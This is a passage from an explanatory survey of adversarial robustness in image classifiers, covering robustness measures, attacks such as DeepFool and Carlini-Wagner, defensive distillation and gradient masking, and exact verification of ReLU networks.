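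| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: ρ | Digits: noise radius | Photos: test error | Photos: ρ | Photos: noise radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 15% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Wide Gaussian kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | – | 16% | 0.04 | – |
| Narrow Gaussian kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | – | 13.1% | 0.06 | – |

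For scale, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. Fawzi and colleagues treat a perturbation a tenth of that distance as too small to change what an image shows.

The linear classifier's noise radius is about 12 times its ρ on the digits and about 24 times on the photographs, as the theory predicts for a flat boundary. The quadratic and cubic classifiers have nearly the same ratios, although their boundaries are curved.

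The evidence for the upper bounds is weaker. The term from the class means is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, and the linear classifiers' ρ is below it in both cases. But the linear digit classifier mislabels 4.8% of its training images, and the error term raises the limit to at least 0.33. The theorem alone would therefore allow a classifier four times as robust as the one trained. For quadratic classifiers, the calculated limits of 1.4 and 0.87 exceed the distances between the classes, so they are too loose to be informative.

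Fawzi and colleagues attribute the small distances to classifiers that are too inflexible for the task's difficulty. On the digits, the more flexible classifiers are mostly more accurate and more robust. On the photographs, the quadratic classifier is more accurate than the linear one but has a slightly smaller ρ. Even the best classifier's boundary is less than a sixth as far from an image as the nearest image of the other class is.

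They also trained convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, stopping each at an error rate of about 35% to make the comparison fair. Adding a second layer increased robustness considerably, but adding a third helped very little, and widening a one-layer network had almost no effect. Changes averaging only 0.3% of the image's length were enough to fool VGG-16 and VGG-19, two very deep networks for photographs. That is a smaller share than for the linear classifier in the table, but the VGG networks had a harder task with many more classes. Limited flexibility fully explains the line example, but it cannot be the only reason deep networks are easy to fool.

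### The two-part definition

Papernot and colleagues adopted ρ in a paper that they posted in 2015 and published in 2016, where they needed a measure for evaluating defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to fool. Their two requirements for a robust network are:

- (i) It is accurate inside and outside its training set.
- (ii) It is a smooth function that classifies inputs "relatively consistently in the neighborhood of a given sample".

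A norm suited to the inputs defines the neighbourhood. A network is more robust when its predicted label stays constant over larger neighbourhoods around natural inputs.

The ink classifier meets the accuracy requirement but fails the consistency requirement. It labels every possible line image correctly, but a change of 0.001 per pixel is enough to reach its decision boundary. A constant function, such as a program that labels every image a 7, is consistent but inaccurate. Fawzi and colleagues also mention this case in a footnote.

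Papernot and colleagues write that they consider only inputs from the natural distribution because otherwise the ideal robust classifier would be a constant function. If every point of the input space needed a neighbourhood of some fixed size with a constant label, only a constant function would qualify, because any other classifier has a boundary with points right next to it. Considering only natural inputs allows other classifiers to qualify, but the constant function is still consistent around those inputs, so only the accuracy requirement excludes it.

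The word "smooth" in (ii) also covers how gradually a network's probabilities change, which is different from whether its labels stay consistent. Scaling down all of the network's logits smooths its probabilities without changing any Δ(x).

### Reading the formulas

Papernot and colleagues then express robustness in two formulas:

ρ_adv(F) = E_μ[Δ_adv(X, F)]

Δ_adv(X, F) = arg min over δX of { ‖δX‖ : F(X + δX) ≠ F(X) }

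X is an input, F is the trained network, and δX is a single symbol for the perturbation. The double bars are a norm, which the user must choose to suit the application. The colon means "such that". E_μ is again the mean over inputs from the distribution μ that the network is supposed to model, and "adv" stands for adversarial. Elsewhere in the paper F(X) is the list of softmax probabilities, but here it has to mean the label, because almost any change to an image alters those probabilities a little.

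The "arg min" in the formula is a mistake and should be "min". The minimum is the size of the smallest perturbation, while the arg min is the perturbation itself, which for a digit image is a list of 784 numbers. Averaging these lists doesn't give the average distance to the boundary, because perturbations in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that two inputs lie at −1 and 1 on a line and the boundary is at 0. The smallest perturbations are +1 and −1, and their mean is 0, although both inputs are at distance 1 from the boundary. The approximation that Papernot and colleagues compute later in the paper does use the minimum.

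The prose around the formula does not match it either. It describes Δ_adv as the smallest perturbation that misclassifies the input "in each of the other classes", while the formula gives the smallest perturbation that produces any other label. If a 3 is 1.2 away from being labelled 8, 2 away from being labelled 5 and further from the rest, the formula gives 1.2. Under the prose definition, there would be nine distances, one per wrong digit, and they would have to be combined somehow. The experiments suggest that Δ_adv was meant to be the smallest of the nine. For each test image, the researchers searched for a perturbation towards each wrong class and counted the pixels it changed. They then averaged the smallest count for each image over the 10,000 test images. Their reported ρ is therefore an L0 measure, given as a percentage of the pixels.

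*Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (Mandal and Guo, 2023) repeats the two requirements and both formulas eight years later. It omits the phrase "each of the other classes" but keeps the "arg min".

A more serious gap is that the formulas contain no true label, so ρ measures only part (ii) of the definition. For a constant function, no perturbation satisfies the condition, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual convention, so ρ takes its best possible value. A classifier that is constant only near the data can also have a high ρ. For example, replacing the −1 in the ink classifier's score with +4 gives all 56 line images positive scores of about 5 and the label "vertical". Accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, while ρ rises from 0.028 to 5.

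Anyone who ranks classifiers by ρ therefore has to report accuracy too. Papernot and colleagues do so, and list preserving accuracy as a separate requirement for any defence. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) similarly separate the two by comparing a network's predictions on noisy inputs both with the correct answers and with its own predictions on the clean inputs. They add that measuring robustness makes no sense if the model fits the data badly.

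### Three readings of an error

The formula for Δ counts any change of label, yet the prose speaks of misclassification, and these are not the same. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new label with. Write x′ for the changed input, f for the classifier's label and c for the true label. A perturbation succeeds under each reading when:

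- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the label differs from the classifier's earlier one.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the label differs from the true label of the original input.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the label differs from the true label of the changed input.

These correspond to the three distances in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*. Earlier work is sometimes hard to classify. Diochnos and colleagues place Szegedy and colleagues under prediction change, but Fawzi and colleagues point out that Szegedy and colleagues averaged the perturbations needed to misclassify the data. In that average, an input that is already misclassified would count as zero.

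A machine that sorts fruit by a single sugar reading shows how the distances differ. Fruit is truly ripe from a reading of 9 upwards, but the machine labels it ripe from 3 upwards. It is therefore wrong about everything from 3 up to 9. Here are the smallest changes in the reading that succeed for three fruits, the second of which the machine misclassifies from the start:

| Reading | True label | Machine's label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
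|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unripe | unripe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | unripe | ripe | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | ripe | ripe | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Mean | | | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The machine already mislabels the fruit at 6, so that fruit's corrupted-instance and error-region distances are zero, but its reading has to fall by 3 before the machine's label changes. The machine mislabels the fruit at 10 once its reading drops just below 9, because the fruit is then unripe but the machine still labels it ripe until the reading falls below 3.

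For any single input, the three readings give at most two different distances. If the classifier labels the input correctly, f(x) equals c(x) and the first two readings are equal. If it doesn't, the last two are both zero. All three can differ only in their averages over inputs. The gap between the first two averages is the error rate times the mean Δ(x) of the misclassified inputs, which is ⅓ × 3 = 1 for the fruit and very small for a network that misclassifies 1% or 2% of its inputs.

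Now suppose that someone corrects the machine's threshold to 9. The prediction-change distances become 8, 3 and 1, and their mean is still 4. A machine that is never wrong has the same ρ as one that is wrong about a third of the fruit. The corrupted-instance mean rises from 3 to 4. The error-region distance becomes infinite, since no change to the reading can produce an error. Diochnos and colleagues regard this as the right result for a perfect classifier and recommend the error-region reading as the default. (They go on to use it to prove limits on robustness for random strings of bits.)

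They also found a large gap between the readings in a standard learning problem. The inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the true label is "yes" if every bit in some hidden set is 1. A learning algorithm called FIND-S starts with the rule that all 100 bits must be 1. Whenever a "yes" example has a 0, it drops that bit from the rule. With 20 bits in the hidden set, only about one string in a million is a "yes". A training set of 7,232 strings almost never contains one, so the rule usually stays unchanged. It then answers "no" to nearly every string, which is nearly always correct.

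Changing the rule's answer on a typical string takes about 50 bit flips, since every 0 has to become a 1. Causing an error takes only about ten, because flipping the zeros in the hidden set changes the true label to "yes" while the rule still gives "no". The rule's average robustness is therefore about 50 bits under the first two readings and about 10 under the third. The first two values are high because the rule, like a constant function, gives the same answer on nearly every string.

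### When the readings agree

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions always agree if the changes considered are too small to alter the true label. Whether the changes are that small depends on the norm and the budget. Fawzi and colleagues discuss how hard it is to choose the norm and budget fairly.

Fawzi and colleagues examine a comparison from a lecture by Goodfellow, in which a 3 and a 7 are 3.96 apart in L2. An L2 budget of 3.96 therefore allows the true digit to change. An L∞ budget of 3.96/28, or about 0.14, seems to prevent this, which would make L∞ the better norm. Fawzi and colleagues object that every change within this L∞ budget is also within the L2 budget, so the L2 budget was bound to allow more images in which the true digit changes. Giving the two sets of allowed images equal volume raises the L∞ budget to about 0.3. They still think L∞ is probably the better choice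 for digits, which are almost purely black and white. But they also drew pale grey pictures of a basketball and a football that differ by less than 0.11 in every pixel, so an L∞ budget of 0.11 allows one ball to turn into the other.

The error-region reading stays correct when the true label changes, but it is hard to apply. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that it typically cannot be measured, because the true labels of changed inputs are usually unavailable. The paper adopts the corrupted-instance reading because it is concerned with measures of risk. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls the corrupted-instance reading "constant-in-the-ball" and the error-region reading "exact-in-the-ball", and finds that the constant-in-the-ball reading is the most widely used.

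Robust accuracy at a budget ε uses the corrupted-instance reading, whereas ρ uses prediction change. Even if ρ used the corrupted-instance reading, it would still be infinite for a constant function. With two equally common classes, the function's distance to an error is zero for half of the inputs and infinite for the other half, so the mean is infinite, but its robust accuracy is 50% at every budget.

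## Estimating the smallest perturbation by attack, 2015 to 2018

An attack searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one at distance 3 from an input x, then Δ(x) is at most 3. The average distance that an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on ρ if the attack succeeds on every input. If the attack finds no adversarial example for x, Δ(x) could still be any size, because the search may have missed one right next to x.

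A weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 20 is at an L2 distance of 4 from the decision boundary. An attack that can only change the first coordinate reaches the boundary at 20/3, or about 6.7, which overstates the distance by two thirds. Carlini and Wagner describe proving a lower bound instead as sound but substantially harder in practice.

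### DeepFool

In 2015 researchers had two main ways to estimate Δ(x) for a deep network. The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues took seconds per image even on small networks, and the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues took a single crude step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to be both quick and accurate, starting from the exact formula for linear classifiers. With two classes and a label given by the sign of a score f(x), it works as follows:

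1. Compute the score and its gradient ∇f(x) at the current point.
2. Treat the score as linear, with the gradient as its weights, and step straight to the boundary of that linear classifier: r = −f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²
3. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The final perturbation is the sum of the steps, enlarged by 2%.

Take the score f(x) = x₁x₂ − 1 and the input (3, 1). The score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 3), so DeepFool's first step is −0.2 × (1, 3), which leads to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 0.12. A second step leads to (2.794, 0.358), almost on the boundary. Before the 2% enlargement, the total perturbation has length 0.674. The nearest boundary point is near (2.92, 0.34), at a distance of 0.662, so DeepFool's perturbation is less than 2% longer than the minimum. The gradient sign method would lower both coordinates equally and need a perturbation of length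 0.83 to reach the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool linearises the difference between each other class's score and the current label's score, then steps to the nearest of the resulting boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this greedy procedure may not find the smallest perturbation, though they believe it comes close.

They summarise a network's robustness by the average perturbation relative to the length of the image:

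ρ̂_adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ ‖r̂(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

Here D is the test set and r̂(x) is the perturbation that the attack finds for x. A value of 0.02 means that changing an image by 2% of its L2 length is enough on average. The table gives estimates of this measure from three attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, divided here into 1,000 classes.

| Network and data | Test error | DeepFool | Penalty method | Gradient sign |
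|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

DeepFool found the smallest perturbations for every network, usually in fewer than three steps. On the first network it took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with more than four seconds for the penalty method.

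The choice of attack can change which network appears more robust. GoogLeNet appears more robust than CaffeNet under the gradient sign method, but DeepFool needs smaller perturbations to fool GoogLeNet than to fool CaffeNet. The comparison puts the gradient sign method at some disadvantage because it measures perturbations in L2, and the method is better suited to L∞. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran the method with one step size for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. When they measured the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in L∞ instead, the gradient sign perturbations were still two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

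A weak attack can also mislead researchers about whether a defence works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network model further on examples made with the gradient sign method and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Estimates from the gradient sign method were too high and did not show the loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass.

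### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of this kind is defensive distillation, the training method for which Papernot and colleagues wrote their two-part definition of robustness. Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one that imitates its probabilities. The defensive version keeps the network the same size and relies on a modified softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

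The constant T is the temperature. Ordinary softmax has T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At T = 20, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
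3. Train a second network of the same design at that temperature, with these probabilities as the labels.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and use it to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the new labels to help because they carry more information. For a badly written 7, the first network might assign probabilities of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", and training on those numbers discourages the second network from being overconfident. They showed that, for fixed logits, raising T shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. They argued that the weights would preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but said that the argument needed further formal analysis. They also acknowledged that a perfect second round of training would reproduce the first network.

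They tested the method with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack uses derivatives to rank pixels by how much changing them would move the output toward a chosen wrong class, sets the highest-ranked ones to a fixed high value and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the chosen class or when more than 112 values have changed. The success rates below are for 900 searches (100 images with nine target classes each) on networks distilled at T = 100. The distilled accuracies are for T = 20.

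| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.51% | 99.05% | 80.95% | 81.39% |
| Attack success | 95.89% | 0.45% | 87.89% | 5.11% |
| Average share of values changed | 1.55% | 14.08% | 0.39% | 2.57% |

The last row is their estimate of ρ in L0. It suggests that distillation made the MNIST network nine times as robust while lowering its accuracy by half a percentage point. The attack also succeeded steadily less often as the temperature rose. On MNIST it succeeded in 91% of searches at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20.

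### Failed searches and the 112-value limit

The limit of 112 values is 14.29% of an MNIST image, barely above the reported average of 14.08%. That average appears in the summary of the experiments, while the detailed results give 13.79% for T = 20. Papernot and colleagues do not explain how they counted failed searches. At T = 20 only 12 of the 900 searches succeeded, so at least 88 of the 100 images had no successful search for any target.

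If each failure counted as about 112 changed pixels, the average would be close to 14.29% regardless of how far away the boundary was. If the average excluded failures, it would describe only the few images on which the attack succeeded. The average isn't an upper bound on ρ in either case, because a failed search sets no limit on Δ(x), and it isn't a lower bound, because a better search might have needed far fewer pixels. The same 112-pixel limit is 3.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, so it affects the 2.57% figure less severely.

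Papernot and colleagues limited the size of changes because people or anomaly detectors might notice larger ones. The limit makes sense when counting successful attacks, but it prevents the average from measuring distance.

### Why the attacks stalled

Papernot and colleagues also found that the gradients had almost disappeared. At T = 100, the mean size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother around its inputs.

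Carlini and Wagner found a different explanation. During training, the softmax divides the logits by the temperature T, so the network learns logits about T times as large to compensate. When the temperature is set back to 1, these large logits enter the softmax undivided. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

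Suppose that every logit is multiplied by 100, so that 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0. The highest probability, p, is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ below 1. Its derivative with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about as small. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to 1 and this derivative to 0, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to follow. But the scaling doesn't change any labels, so the decision boundary does not move.

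The remedy is to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* and made two other small changes to the pixel attack. The modified attack reached its target in 96.4% of cases on a network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average, and in 86% of cases on an ordinary network, changing 45. This comparison gives no sign that distillation protects a network, but it does not show that distillation weakens one, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

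The original pixel attack also fails on distilled networks, but rounding is not the cause, because the attack uses gradients of the logits, which do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to the attack treating all logit changes as equally important. It will not change a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the change also raises another class's logit by 15, even if that other class still has no chance of being predicted. The attack rules out pixels for this reason more often when logits are larger.

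Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distilled networks also resist the fast gradient sign method. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T does not make that attack succeed against them, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### An attack on the logits

For their main measurements, Carlini and Wagner built a stronger attack. Given an image x and a target class t, it solves

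minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′) is the list of logits for the changed image x′. With κ = 0, which they used for measuring distances, f is the amount by which the best rival's logit exceeds the target's, and it falls to zero when the target's logit matches the rival's. The attack therefore looks for a small change that closes this gap. The method of Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the size of the change by c, but this attack multiplies f by c, so it looks for the smallest c that works.

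Using logit differences solves the problem of saturated probabilities. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, it also multiplies f by 100, and dividing c by 100 gives the same optimization problem as before. The usual training loss does not scale this way, and it caused trouble even without distillation. Its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the search should keep the change small.

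The L2 version runs gradient descent from several random starting points and tries a range of values for c. The other two versions work around norms that gradient descent handles badly:

- For L0, the attack runs the L2 version, freezes the pixel that contributes least and repeats with the remaining pixels until the L2 version fails.
- For L∞, it penalises every pixel change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold until some change has to exceed it.

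Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with ordinary and distilled networks they trained themselves, using the same design and a distillation temperature of 100. Earlier attacks also failed on these distilled networks, which suggests that the networks were close to the originals. The new attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms. The table gives their average distances for the easiest of the nine target classes and for a random one.

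| Data and norm | Easiest, ordinary | Easiest, distilled | Random, ordinary | Random, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 8.5 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.7 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 5.9 | 7.4 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

(The 0.002 looks like a misprint. It is less than a tenth of the distance for a random target, while the other easiest distances are about half of it or more.)

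Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation adds almost no value is fair for MNIST, but less so for CIFAR-10. For a random target, the distances rose by 13% to 25% on MNIST, while the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80% on CIFAR-10. These distances are upper bounds from one pair of networks, so the increase could come from the distilled network itself or from the attack doing slightly worse on it. Either way, the distilled network's distances are still small, and the increase is far below the ninefold gain reported earlier.

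On the MNIST network defended by distillation, the new attack changed 19 pixels, or 2.4% of the image, compared with the earlier estimate of 14.08%. Papernot and colleagues took the easiest target for each image, and on that basis the new attack changed 10 pixels, or 1.3%, an elevenfold reduction. For the undefended network, the estimate fell from 1.55% to 1.1%.

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old pixel attack again quickly became less successful as the temperature rose. With the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05, so the temperature had affected the old attack but not the distance to the boundary.

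Carlini and Wagner also tested the distilled network without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. Raising κ makes the search continue until the target class's logit leads by a wider margin, and the resulting examples transfer more often. Nearly all transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20, and to the distilled network at κ = 40.

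### Gradient masking

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade their defence. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which the defence destroys the gradients that attacks need instead of reducing the network's errors. Their proposed variant keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. It lowered accuracy on MNIST by about one percentage point and handled many altered digits correctly, though they call the evaluation preliminary.

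Other defences had the same problem as distillation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine argued that their methods withstood attackers with full access to the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

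Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the code the same, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A somewhat larger change does alter the code and can cause an error. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute gradients. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide a search over many steps.

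Other defences transform the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker overcomes this by averaging gradients over many draws. Still others run the image through a long chain of computations in which gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can replace that chain with a simpler approximation. The table shows robust accuracy for L∞ perturbations of up to 0.031, first in the defenders' own tests and then under the new attacks.

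| Defence | Defenders' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which first moves the image towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training fits a network to the worst perturbed images that an attack can find. Without thermometer encoding, an adversarially trained network kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness originally reported for the method. Adding the encoding therefore made the network less robust, even though it appeared much more robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed the loss to the weak attack used in training, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

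They list several signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many small steps.
- Attacks without access to the network succeed more often than attacks with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient methods find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.

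The last sign is decisive, because an attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the image with one from another class. Defensive distillation showed the second sign, since examples made on an ordinary network fooled the distilled network when direct attacks could not. The absence of all five signs does not prove that a classifier is robust, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

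They also recommend running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. Suppose one attack finds distances of 1 and 5 for two images, and another finds 4 and 2. Each attack averages 3, but the smallest distances are 1 and 2, and their average of 1.5 is still a valid upper bound and much tighter.

### Testing the evaluation itself

A failed attack is more informative when the researcher knows that an adversarial example exists. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) guarantees one by keeping the network's feature layers and attaching a new two-class output for each test image. The new output separates points well inside the allowed distance from points at its edge, so the image must have an adversarial example within that distance. If the attack often misses it, or does little better than random guessing, its failures on the original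 network are little evidence that the network is robust.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, proposed another check. A canary is a training image to which the researcher deliberately gives a wrong label. The method has three steps:

1. Take 1% of the training images, choosing those that a reference network places nearest to a boundary, and relabel each with that network's second choice.
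2. Train the defended network on the altered data and keep the canaries for which it has learned the wrong label.
3. Attack these canaries to see whether a small perturbation brings back the original label.

Jung and Szyller use the linear approximation again to choose the images. They calculate how far the true label's score exceeds the runner-up's, then subtract the most that an L∞ change of ε could reduce this gap if the scores were linear.

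On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, an ordinary attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the network had labelled correctly. With the same budget, the attack restored the original label of 91.10% of the learned canaries, and a budget of 4/255 was enough for 61.13% of them. Retraining with two other random seeds gave recovery rates of 88.45% and 88.99%. Ordinary attacks succeeded at similar rates against two other defences, but the canary recovery rates for those defences were 88.59% and 64.29%.

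Jung and Szyller used the same kind of 20-step gradient search in both cases but changed the choice of inputs, so the gap between 36.82% and 91.10% does not show that the ordinary attack was too weak. As a control, they used 500 training images that had kept their true labels, matched to the canaries by class and estimated distance to the boundary. The network still gave 23.8% of these images the runner-up label. The attack corrected 99.16% of those errors, with a smaller average perturbation than for the canaries (2.82/255 against 3.87/255). Easily changed predictions therefore occurred even without the false labels, which mainly made them more common.

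Canaries are thus better at exposing fragile inputs than at testing an attack. Unlike the 2022 test, they don't guarantee that a suitable perturbation exists within the budget, so a canary could keep its false label either because the search was weak or because the boundary is far away.

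## Exact distances and proven lower bounds, 2017 to 2026

A verifier is a program that uses proof to determine whether a failed attack missed an adversarial example. Meng and colleagues call a proof method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. Given an image x and a distance δ, a sound and complete verifier either returns an adversarial example within δ of x or proves that none exists.

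Early verifiers could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) raised this to 300, in tests on 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### Turning a network into linear constraints

These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Everything else between the input and the logits is linear. The limit of δ on each pixel's change and the condition that some other class's logit exceeds the current label's are also linear. A ReLU is linear too once we know whether it is on (its input is positive and passes through unchanged) or off (its output is zero).

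Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable a that is 1 for on and 0 for off. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0.

Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, whose label is the sign of g:

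h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

g(x) = 1 − 5h₁ − 5h₂

At the input (0, 0) both ReLUs are off and g = 1. The gradient is zero there, which stalls gradient attacks, but a verifier can still find the nearest boundary point by solving a linear problem for each combination of on and off:

| h₁ | h₂ | Where g = 0 | A nearest point | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | nowhere, since g is always 1 | – | – |
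| on | off | x₁ − x₂ = 0.4 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ = 0.8 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| on | on | x₁ = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 |

The smallest distance is 0.2, and that is Δ(x) exactly.

With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 ReLUs is about 10⁹⁰. Most of them can't occur near a given input. In the example, neither ReLU can turn on if each coordinate moves by at most 0.1, so one case remains. At δ = 0.25 only h₁ can turn on, which leaves two cases. Larger distances leave more ReLUs undecided and take longer to check. For one aircraft input, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove that no adversarial example exists within 0.01, and about four hours to prove it for 0.1.

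Their program first looks for a solution to the linear constraints alone, then repairs any ReLU whose input and output don't match. It splits a ReLU into separate on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds on every ReLU, then compute tighter ones only for ReLUs not yet shown to be always active or always inactive. Their verifier handled some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier and an L∞ budget of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest have none. The classifier's robust accuracy at that budget is therefore exactly 95.62%, and no stronger attack could lower it.

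### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues consider a general form of the problem, which asks whether some input that meets one set of linear constraints produces an output that meets another. They argue that this is NP-complete. A "yes" is quick to check, because a single linear program can confirm it given the right on/off pattern. But a fast method for finding the answer in every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

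The argument turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether some assignment makes at least one of the three true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates a clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This gives 1 if any of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and an assignment satisfies the formula if the total is n.

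A network's inputs can also take values such as ½, which stand for neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues add a component to exclude these values, but it doesn't work as printed. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and requires the result to be between 0 and ε. An input of x = ½ gives 0, so it is allowed.

The repair is to subtract n · (x − max(0, 2x − 1)) from the total for each variable x. When x is between 0 and 1, the part in parentheses is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. After this subtraction, rounding an input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total, so the total can exceed n − ½ only if the formula has a solution.

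The repaired network also shows that finding adversarial examples is this hard. Let the label be "yes" when the total exceeds n − ½ and "no" otherwise. The input with every coordinate at ½ gets a "no", and every input with coordinates between 0 and 1 is within an L∞ distance of ½ from it. An adversarial example within that distance therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

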